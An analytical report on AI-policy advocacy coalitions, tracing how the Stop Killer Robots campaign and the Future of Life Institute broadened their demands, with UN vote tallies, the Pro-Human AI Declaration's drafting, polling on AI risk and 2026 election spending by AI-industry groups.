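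Rosert and Sauer (2020), two scholars outside the campaign, explain in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* why a plain ban was hard to defend. Unlike a landmine, which is a recognisable object, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and the same machine may act alone for one task and under supervision for the next, so campaigners can't easily sort weapons into good and bad ones. Rosert and Sauer also thought that armies could sometimes use autonomous weapons lawfully. They advised the campaign to argue from human dignity and to call for a legal duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban. The campaign was already moving that way, though it still called for a ban on the two kinds of weapon it considered worst.

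The change narrowed the ban but widened the range of weapons that a treaty would cover. It also eased the problem of missile defences, which don't normally target people and so could be regulated rather than banned.

More states could support the new demand. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 governments in favour of a ban in May 2020, and by August 2026 the campaign counted 130 in favour of some legally binding instrument. The two figures measure different things, and autonomous weapons had reached the battlefield between the two counts, so the new wording explains only part of the increase. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose president had seemed to lean towards regulation in 2011, now recommends much the same combination of bans and restrictions as the campaign. But the draft text that states had discussed in Geneva by August 2026 contained no ban on weapons that target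 people.

### Policing, personal data and "digital dehumanisation"

Participants in the 2013 legal workshop wanted to consider human rights law and policing, because a government might otherwise avoid the ban by claiming that it was not fighting a war. Member groups continued to raise the issue. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots* reports that when Amnesty backed the campaign, one of its researchers complained that people had largely overlooked police use, although drones that could fire tear gas and electric-shock darts already existed.

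The campaign then adopted a much broader vision. In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022), it supported human control over emerging technologies that affect "our lives, livelihoods and relations with each other". The campaign's *Annual Report 2022* (2024) opened with a warning about "digital dehumanisation", roughly the reduction of people to data that machines sort and act on, but the treaty it sought was still about weapons.

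In 2025 Nicole van Rooijen, who became the campaign's executive director that January, announced that its mandate would widen to include AI-enabled targeting, "decision-support" systems that advise commanders, and the automation of harm by armed groups more generally. She also described a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without consent.

The war in Gaza was one of the main reasons the campaign widened its limits. In a submission to the UN that year, Stop Killer Robots said it was horrified by reports that Israel had used AI systems to suggest human targets. A person still approves such a strike, so the 2013 limits excluded these systems, as they did drones. But an officer who approves a machine's suggestions without checking them is much like the man in Moyes's example who presses a button when a light comes on. The original test was whether a human was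 involved, but many members cared more about whether the human was really deciding.

Van Rooijen set limits on the expansion. The treaty remains the main objective, and the campaign doesn't aim to be the expert on every stage of the pipeline. Membership grew by 10 per cent in 2025, so the wider mandate caused no visible mass departure. Human Rights Watch took up similar concerns in June 2026. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argued that AI lets armies attack too fast for proper precautions and can weaken the judgment of the people it advises.

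Governments mostly dealt with these wider concerns separately. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The campaign had setbacks in the talks on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on weakening the experts' final text. The expert group cut a reference to ethics and limited the text's scope to the laws of war, which leaves out most policing.

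### From Geneva to New York, and partly back

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2019, the campaign warned delegates that willing states would take the issue elsewhere if the talks produced nothing (Human Rights Watch, 2019). When the 2021 review conference failed to agree on negotiations, the campaign accused the United States, Russia and a few others of holding the majority "hostage", in a press release published by UNA-UK, a member group.

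Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had each left the Geneva talks after one failed attempt. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two review cycles, and attributes part of the delay to the pandemic. Rosert and Sauer had advised against leaving because they saw too few supporters and no government leading the effort as Canada had on landmines. They suggested challenging the custom of deciding by consensus instead. Human Rights Watch disagreed, and its *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urged countries to find a forum that could produce a treaty.

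The campaign's allies took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Seventy states issued a joint statement there in October 2022, and a year later the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved its first resolution on the subject. WILPF UK, the British branch of a founding member, called the vote "a huge win" in *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed*. The 2024 resolution set up informal talks in New York, as Klare explains in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The campaign hoped to use them to discuss the ethical and human rights questions that the Geneva talks neglected. But Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that a few states had weakened the resolution, so that formal work towards a treaty stayed in Geneva.

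Stop Killer Robots again welcomed a large majority in 2025. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported another large majority on 29 October 2026 for a resolution urging negotiations.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | WILPF UK |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Klare |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Stop Killer Robots |
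| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Excélsior |

Support has been high but flat, including in the full Assembly's later votes, where 152 states voted in favour in 2023, 166 in 2024 and 164 in 2025. In 2026, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Several of those countries are leading developers of autonomous weapons, and the resolutions don't bind them.

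The Geneva review conference of November 2026 therefore mattered more. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 states supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Early on 21 November the conference settled for two more years of work. A group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The campaign called it a "watered-down mandate", as quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

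The campaign explained in August that Article 8 of the convention offers another way to start negotiations. Any state can propose a new protocol, and if at least 65 parties agree, a negotiating conference must follow. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations. Supporters may therefore already have enough votes, though a government that wants to negotiate with Washington and Moscow might not vote to bypass them. The campaign now says that starting negotiations matters more than which forum hosts them.

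### How far the comparison with advanced AI goes

Groups that campaign on superintelligence face some of the same choices. Like PauseAI US, the weapons campaign let people with different fears share one demand, and it kept that demand manageable by refusing to add drones. It also began without victims. Laura Boillot of Article 36 told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that earlier campaigns had relied on the stories of people injured by landmines and cluster bombs, which nobody could do for weapons that no army had used. Campaigners on extinction risk have the same difficulty, and may also be drawn to nearby harms that already have victims, as the weapons campaign was over Gaza.

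The weapons campaign, however, had an easier subject than AI coalitions do. Autonomous weapons are hard to define, but they are all weapons, and the laws of war already require armies to spare civilians. A general-purpose AI model might write software, advise patients and help design a pathogen. A rule on building such models affects all these uses, so many more industries and interest groups have reasons to join the debate or resist the rule. The founders of the weapons campaign also knew one another from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, while many of the groups now meeting in AI coalitions have little shared history.

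A coalition compromises differently with diplomats than with legislators. In Geneva the campaign could support a weak draft as a basis for negotiation, criticise it for omitting a ban on weapons that target people, and do the same the next year. The sponsors of a state bill must decide by the end of the session whether to accept an amendment. But a legislature can pass a law over the objections of a determined minority, whereas two or three governments have blocked binding weapons rules for more than a decade.

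Companies also matter more in the politics of advanced AI than in the politics of autonomous weapons. The campaign has spent most of its effort on governments because they buy weapons and would sign the treaty that restricts them. It has recently begun to approach investors as well, with a joint statement in 2025 calling for a treaty. In February of that year, Google's parent company, Alphabet, abandoned its pledge not to use AI for weapons, and no treaty prevented it from doing so.

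## How did the Future of Life Institute move from a pause letter to a 33-point declaration?

In July 2015, its second year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 had introduced. In 2026, the phrase became the title of one of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, although none of them deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

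Some of the institute's earliest texts covered jobs, privacy and the law, and its narrowest text came out less than five months before its broadest. This doesn't fit well with the idea that it started with extinction and added other harms later. The institute's requests changed more than the range of harms it covered, moving from advice for scientists to demands for laws restricting companies.

### Advice to researchers

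In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the institute published a one-page letter on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The letter called only for more research. A longer attached document listed topics such as how automation would affect wages, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and how people could keep control of machines that improve themselves. More than 8,000 people signed the letter, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google had bought the year before. An AI company could sign without giving anything up, since the letter praised the benefits of AI and did not call for anyone to stop developing it.

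The weapons letter that July made a firmer demand, but of governments and armies.

In January 2017 the institute invited more than 100 people to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree on principles for AI. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of attendees supported. Five concerned research. Thirteen concerned ethics and values, including privacy, liberty, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. Five concerned longer-term issues, the last being that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The supporters included Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, as well as people from Google, Intel and Apple, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026).

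The Asilomar principles covered almost as many subjects as the 2026 Declaration. They were much easier for companies to accept because they described good conduct without assigning anyone to enforce it.

### A pause, a sentence and a prohibition

The 2023 pause letter was the first that could have cost the leading laboratories money. It called on them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter expressed fears as questions about propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. It also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Most of these demands would have helped against present harms too, but the pause got nearly all the attention. The laboratories did not pause.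 Musk signed the letter and then, as Dawn notes, founded his own laboratory, xAI.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had initiated it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the pause letter, but all three signed this statement, which described a serious risk without committing them to any particular action.

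In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a text of about the same length that did contain a demand. It called only for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely, and strong public support. A short preamble listed fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the institute, links to a list of the first signatories, which includes the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates.

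Bannon and Rice therefore signed the same text before the institute widened its demands. A narrow demand was enough to attract famous people from both parties. In 2026 the institute mainly gained the support of organisations, such as unions, churches and parents' groups, which have members of their own to persuade.

| Text | Length | Harms named | Main demand | Signatories | Place of AI companies |
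|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | One page, plus a research agenda | Unspecified "pitfalls"; the agenda adds jobs, law, weapons and loss of control | More research | More than 8,000 people | Their scientists signed |
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | One page | Arms race, assassination, oppression | Ban on offensive autonomous weapons | More than 30,000 people | Their scientists signed |
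| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 23 principles | Arms race, lost privacy, accidents, catastrophe | Good conduct | Thousands of people | Their leaders helped to write it |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | Propaganda, job loss, loss of control | Six-month pause, then regulation | More than 30,000 people | The letter was addressed to them |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Extinction | Make the risk a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and executives | Heads of three leading laboratories signed |
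| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words, plus a preamble | Obsolescence, lost liberty, extinction | Conditional prohibition | More than 100,000 people | No head of a leading laboratory signed |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, about 800 words | Many, but not extinction by name | The same prohibition and many other rules | 908 people and 313 organisations by December 2026 | Organisers kept them out of the drafting |

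The Center for AI Safety has moved in a similar direction, though less far. Its October 2026 newsletter, *AISN #83*, cites mass surveillance and effects on children when it promotes the Team Human campaign, but the campaign still makes only one demand.

### Making the Declaration

Coalition members wrote the Declaration in several in-person workshops and finalised it after a ratification meeting in New Orleans, according to Hardin. At least one earlier gathering, which Joe Allen of Humans First described to Nguyen as a proof of concept, took place in Manhattan. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, also spent months talking privately with possible allies. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the text but could not get to New Orleans. She found that her union's rules for AI in schools already resembled the institute's ideas, and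 said the two had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

The meeting probably took place from 26 to 28 January. The event's own web page, which carries the New Orleans version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, gives those dates, and attendees had to rely on them to book flights. Nguyen places the meeting in early January, and Attack of the Fanboy repeats that. Richardson also supports a January meeting but doesn't name the day.

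About 90 people met in a Marriott hotel, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear at a meeting but not who said it. The institute invited nobody from the big AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests dominate other events through their size and funding. The institute did not exclude everyone who had run an AI business, since the event page lists Connor Leahy as chief executive of Conjecture, a safety start-up.

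Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, opened the meeting. Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, an account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, reports that he accused companies of running a "race to replace" people instead of building tools to help them. He praised the possible benefits of AI for medicine, education and the climate, and asked the participants to produce a declaration before they left. Their discussions followed three questions:

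- Will AI concentrate wealth and power or distribute them? Participants talked about unions as a counterweight to companies, and complained that AI was drawing investment away from fields such as biotechnology.
- Will it improve or erode human dignity? They discussed chatbots that imitate intimacy, despair among young men, and religious leaders who feel unprepared for AI.
- Will it improve or erode personal freedom and privacy? Some compared the big platforms to feudal manors.

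These questions closely match three of the Declaration's five themes, and Aguirre's opening remarks about superintelligence correspond to a fourth, on keeping humans in charge. So the institute had probably decided on much of the structure before anyone arrived.

Some of the Declaration's wording comes from the Asilomar principles, although Aguirre told Nguyen that it was not an attempt to redo them. "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" appears in both. Both also include the idea that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and the 2026 version adds who was responsible. Other principles became much stricter. The Asilomar principles required strict safety measures for self-improving and self-replicating AI, whereas the Declaration rules out designing systems that can do either on their own. The clause on superintelligence comes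 almost word for word from the October 2025 statement, but it requires a consensus that developers "can" proceed safely rather than that they "will", which is slightly easier to satisfy.

Participants then approved the principles, and Nguyen reports that even the least popular had 94 per cent support. That is impressive given who was there, but less so because some of the wording, such as "genuine value creation", is so general that few people would vote against it.

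The New Orleans text and the published one are nearly identical. The main difference is that the New Orleans version lists a principle called "Capability Honesty", which requires companies to describe their systems accurately, under both the first theme and the fifth, while the final text lists it only once. Hardin counts 33 principles and the news agency AFP, in the report that Dawn printed, counts 34, so AFP may have been working from a version with the repetition.

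Ekō's petition page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dates the text to 28 January, the last day of the meeting. The institute released it on 4 March and seems to have spent the five weeks in between gathering endorsements and running a poll rather than revising the wording.

The institute, not the participants, wrote the preamble that went out under the coalition's name, as the institute's copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* states. The preamble contains some of the angriest language, including the charge that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. That copy ends with a link to "The Merge", an essay in which Altman discussed people merging with machines. It asks signatories to agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so they can sign while objecting to details.

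### What the 33 principles cover

The official themes group some quite different concerns together. Sorting the principles by the main harm each addresses separates these concerns more clearly, though a few principles could go in more than one row.

| Harm | Principles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Human control; meaningful human control; no superintelligence race; off-switch; no reckless architectures; independent oversight | 6 |
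| Concentrated wealth and power | Monopolies; shared prosperity; corporate welfare; genuine value; democratic authority; societal lock-in; regulatory capture | 7 |
| Damage to children, relationships and mental health | Family and community bonds; child protection; right to grow; chatbot testing; addiction; enfeeblement | 6 |
| Deception | Capability honesty; labelling; false identity | 3 |
| Lost freedom and privacy | Liberty; data rights; psychological privacy | 3 |
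| Companies escaping responsibility | Liability shield; developer liability; executives' personal liability; safety standards; failure transparency; duties of care in professions | 6 |
| No single harm | AI personhood; trustworthiness | 2 |

Six of the 33 principles are mainly about losing control of AI, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration. But those six include some of its most drastic demands. Besides the prohibition on superintelligence, the signatories want independent reviewers to examine highly autonomous systems before anyone builds them and to have the power to forbid them. Those rules, if enacted, would restrict AI companies far more than the 2023 pause would have.

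The prohibition on superintelligence is third on the list, after two general statements about human control, and has no special prominence. In the press release, Hardin gives three examples of specific principles: refusing AI legal personhood, labelling AI-generated content and holding executives criminally liable. Dawn's report has the same three. The press release does not mention the prohibition. Tegmark mentioned superintelligence to AFP, but he described it as something that could replace every human job.

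Autonomous weapons are the most surprising omission. Allen told Nguyen that the group had quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, a cause the institute had supported since 2015. The final text forbids only AI that can control weapons of mass destruction. The principles on human control could cover an autonomous drone, but an arms company could easily argue that they don't.

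### Who attended and who signed

The event page lists about 100 people, including a dozen of the institute's staff and several from the company that ran the meeting. The rest came from a wide range of groups. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, sent two people, and the American Civil Liberties Union sent its head of analytics. The list also includes people from unions, clergy, the mothers of two teenagers who had died, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Attendees from AI safety groups included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, and three people from the Center for AI Safety.

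Many of the organisations in the room are not on the Declaration's list of organisational signatories, which the institute published alongside its poll. Heritage, the ACLU and the Center for AI Safety are missing. So is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, although Bourgon signed as an individual, as did Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The missing organisations don't necessarily disagree with the Declaration. An employee can sign in a minute, but a large organisation may need its lawyers or board to agree, and some organisations refuse to sign anything they did not write.

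Most of the Declaration's famous endorsers came later. The event page does not list Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio or the businessman Richard Branson, all of whom endorsed the text. Most of them had already signed the superintelligence statement, so the institute knew to ask them.

At the launch, more than 40 organisations backed the Declaration, according to InfoCom's *Συμμαχία ηγετών υπογράφει διακήρυξη ζητώντας όρια στην ανάπτυξη της ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. By December it had the backing of 313 organisations and more than 900 individuals. The number of organisations is less impressive than it looks, because the published list repeats at least a dozen names and includes a photographer, a travel business and a translator training centre alongside the American Federation of Teachers. The newer individual signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run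 AI at Microsoft, and his name is now among the four at the top of the page. The institute therefore accepted support from industry after keeping it out of the drafting.

Two organisations attached conditions or additions. One of them, Project Liberty Institute, said it was signing in strong support of the Declaration's "animating vision", but warned that some provisions on liability and AI market competition "will need elaboration" before they could become policy. The Declaration would make developers liable for defects and inadequate safety controls. Anyone drafting a bill would immediately have to decide how much evidence a victim needs and whether a small developer faces the same duties as Google.

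The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour body, published a longer supplement that endorsed the spirit of the principles and listed eight policies of its own, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a role for workers in AI research. The Declaration contains no principle on collective bargaining. The supplement shows how an ally can join a broad coalition without dropping its own priorities, but it leaves the labour movement's most concrete demands outside the common text. Early coverage said the AFL-CIO itself had signed, and The Verge later corrected Nguyen's article to say that only the Tech Institute had.

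### The poll

The Future of Life Institute and the firm Tavern Research polled 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, between the New Orleans meeting and the launch. Javorsky told Nguyen that a room full of campaigners might think they were representative when they were not, so the institute wanted to test the principles on other people.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes two kinds of question. In the first, voters chose between two opposing statements. One statement in the broadest pair described a future in which humans stay in charge, children and privacy have strong protection and companies are accountable for harms. The other described a future in which AI moves fast, governments avoid heavy rules and markets decide what works. Voters preferred the first by 80 per cent to 10, with 10 per cent unsure. It was chosen by 89 per cent of people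 who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73 per cent of Trump voters.

The second kind asked how far voters agreed with a single principle. The two kinds produce different numbers on similar subjects, which explains some of the confusion in the published figures. According to the Declaration's page, 73 per cent "want children protected from manipulative AI". Those voters had chosen a statement about both children and relationships over an alternative that would let AI act as a tutor, coach or companion. According to Hardin's press release, 77 per cent agreed with a single sentence saying that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment.

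Accounts of the poll results still differ. Hardin says the most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control, had 83 per cent support, and that the principle on exploiting children came second. The poll report gives 85 per cent for human authority to guide and override AI systems, 83 per cent each for off-switches and for honesty about capabilities, and 78 per cent for AI identifying itself. Nguyen gives the highest result as 80 per cent, which is the figure for the broadest pair. The institute may have combined or relabelled some items, but it doesn't say so. The two-point gap between Hardin's top figure and the poll report's hardly matters, because the margin of error is 4.7 points either way.

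That margin of 4.7 points is rather wide for a sample of 1,004 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.1 points, and one of about 435 people would have a margin of 4.7. The institute weighted the answers by party vote, age, race and other traits, and by whether people passed attention checks about made-up politicians and policies. Weighting can make a sample more representative, but it usually makes the estimates less precise.

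The design of the paired questions is a more serious problem. The first statement in the broadest pair combines several attractive things, so a voter who cares only about children or only about privacy has a reason to choose it. The second offers little to anyone outside the industry. As the institute summarises them, neither involves competition with China, which was the reason House Speaker Mike Johnson gave for rejecting a moratorium in WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The poll is good evidence that voters dislike the idea of unregulated AI, but it doesn't measure how many would still want strict rules if they thought the rules had drawbacks.

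On superintelligence, 69 per cent agreed with the prohibition and 9 per cent disagreed, which leaves more than a fifth with no firm view. The prohibition had been the institute's whole message in October. Although a large majority supported it, agreement was slightly lower than for any other single principle the institute reports on.

### Advertising, and a second coalition

The institute announced a national advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, on 9 February 2026, before it published the Declaration. It planned to spend up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute told AFP that AI was already affecting these states' economies. All five also had US Senate elections that November. As a charity the institute could not support candidates, as Nguyen points out, but it could make AI a subject that candidates had to discuss. The Declaration's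 page sends visitors to the campaign's website to join a mailing list, so the principles also help recruit people for later campaigns.

In March 2026 the institute also agreed to help Florida's state agencies protect families from AI companion apps. It would produce a curriculum to train crisis counsellors to recognise dangerous attachments to chatbots, and a form for reporting harm. This is frame extension as Benford and Snow describe it, because the institute was putting its own effort into a present harm, and the training does nothing to prevent superintelligence.

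According to a summary of TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, Tegmark argues that child safety is the most likely way to get a legal requirement to test AI products before release, and that legislators could later extend the requirement to wider risks. This argument applies to the Declaration's principle on chatbot testing but is harder to apply to the Florida curriculum.

On 15 September 2026 the institute held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom, with nearly 300 people. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, which goes further than the Declaration's conditional prohibition. He also hoped for a treaty with China to pause advanced development. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to stop exchanging chips and knowledge with China and to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. WKAR reports that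 the two agreed on little about how to regulate AI. Both could support the same 33 principles because the principles leave such choices open.

The same day, also in Washington, Project Liberty announced its umbrella body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which shares a name and some people with the Declaration. Aguirre is a co-founder. The coalition's chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, endorsed the Declaration as president of Project Liberty Institute, the group that had reservations about liability. The coalition's executive director, Lara Galinsky, was at the New Orleans meeting.

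The Pro-Human AI Coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". It complains that a few corporations are deciding how AI works, who owns people's data and who profits. Besides policy and technology, it plans to work with "middle powers" (countries other than the United States and China), develop campaign messages and create demand for better AI products.

This programme keeps the Declaration's concerns with concentrated power, personal data and shared prosperity, and adds a plan to build and sell alternatives. But its stated aims do not include the prohibition on superintelligence, criminal penalties for executives or the protection of children. This may be partly because the programme's members include research bodies such as the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, none of which is on the Declaration's list of organisations, and which might not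 have joined a campaign for a ban.

The Future of Life Institute shares the steering committee with four other bodies, so it cannot set the coalition's programme alone. It has not dropped its demand for a ban, which is still in the Declaration and in the October 2025 statement. It can pursue different demands through different bodies. On 15 September, it helped launch a coalition that does not call for a ban, while also giving Sanders a platform to call for one.

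## What pushes coalitions to widen their agenda?

The Future of Life Institute went from a 30-word demand to 33 principles in less than five months. Changes like this have five plausible explanations. Voters may care more about other harms, or the industry's spending on elections may have forced safety groups to look for allies. New groups may have arrived with causes of their own. Safety advocates may have changed their minds about how a catastrophe would happen, or donors may have started to pay for a different kind of campaign. Each explanation has some evidence behind it, but none easily explains every case.

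### What voters worry about

Campaigners who want a wider agenda often cite the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. In June 2025 it surveyed more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that 60 per cent were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57 per cent about mass unemployment. Existential risk came last among people's possible concerns about AI, Seismic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*).

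Some campaigners also make the doubtful claim that Seismic found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites the same Seismic survey as evidence that this concern has held steady at around 60 per cent, and Trippenbach and Scala both work for Seismic. The apparent fall may come from comparing two differently worded questions.

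Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned.

These results are compatible, because people can be concerned about many things but can rank only one first. For example, a mother might be very worried about losing her job and about her son's chatbot, and somewhat worried about extinction. She would be among Quinnipiac's 73 per cent and would also rank extinction last.

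The choice of answers affects poll results too. Politico's pollsters offered several grades of risk that same month. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. A campaigner could truthfully say that 17, 37 or 63 per cent of Americans fear extinction, depending on which answers she counts.

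Opinion may also have changed between the two polls, because Quinnipiac's came 15 months after Seismic's and followed a summer of news about rogue AI agents. The Existential Risk Observatory tracks how many Americans have heard of existential risk from AI. In *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, it reported that awareness was rising faster and suggested that the summer's events might explain this.

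People who believe in a danger don't necessarily vote on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about one in 13 of those who thought it likely made AI a priority, barely more than among everyone else. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a much higher figure, with just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries putting AI development among their top concerns, but these were concerns for the next five years.

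Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages might make people act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025 they wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four. Participants picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best. Those about children came second and scored more consistently than those on any other theme. Existential risk came last overall. According to the abstract, it also came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

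This method ranks the themes, so one of the six has to come last even if all of them would persuade people. The top-ranked themes also have weaknesses. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the remedy, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the British group Social Change Lab asked donors for $52,750 for message experiments. The group reported a trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100, but jobs scored only 58.

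Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI, and a talk on existential risk at Harvard gives some reason to doubt that it does. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and those who knew least changed their estimates most. The audience didn't recoil from the subject, though people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, as their starting estimate suggests.

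Public priorities give groups a good reason to talk about jobs and children, but they don't explain when groups started to do so, because people already ranked AI's risks to society low in a 2019 survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. They also don't fully explain which harms groups chose. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of Americans in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll opposed an AI data centre in their community. Environmental harms also topped the British index. Yet none of the Declaration's 33 principles is about data centres or electricity bills.

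### The industry's election money

Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry political funds launched in August 2025, wants Congress to set one national framework for AI in place of state rules. It had raised $125 million by the end of that year. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces its method to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund in the 2024 elections. The fund's managers raise far more than they need for any one race, spend heavily against a few critics and give money to friendly candidates in both parties, so other politicians have a reason to stay quiet.

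The first critic it targeted was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill mainly about catastrophic risk. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* explains that the bill requires large AI companies to publish security protocols and disclose serious incidents. They must also ensure that their models create no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of economic losses above $1 billion. But when Weigel asked about the attack for *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025), Bores said the companies feared him as an obstacle to their control "over the American worker, over our kids, over the environment".

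A candidate attacked with industry money has to explain to voters across his district why the attack matters to them. The money can therefore widen what he talks about without changing the bill. Industry money probably affects advocacy groups in a similar way. A group that can't match the industry's $125 million needs allies who can bring voters, and those allies will want their own concerns on the agenda.

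Some of the response, however, was more money. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News) reports that Public First's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta set up a separate fund, partly to resist state-level regulation. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group critical of the industry, spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, a Democratic congressman in California and a Republican in Montana, both of whom lost.

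NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the two largest networks, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
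| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

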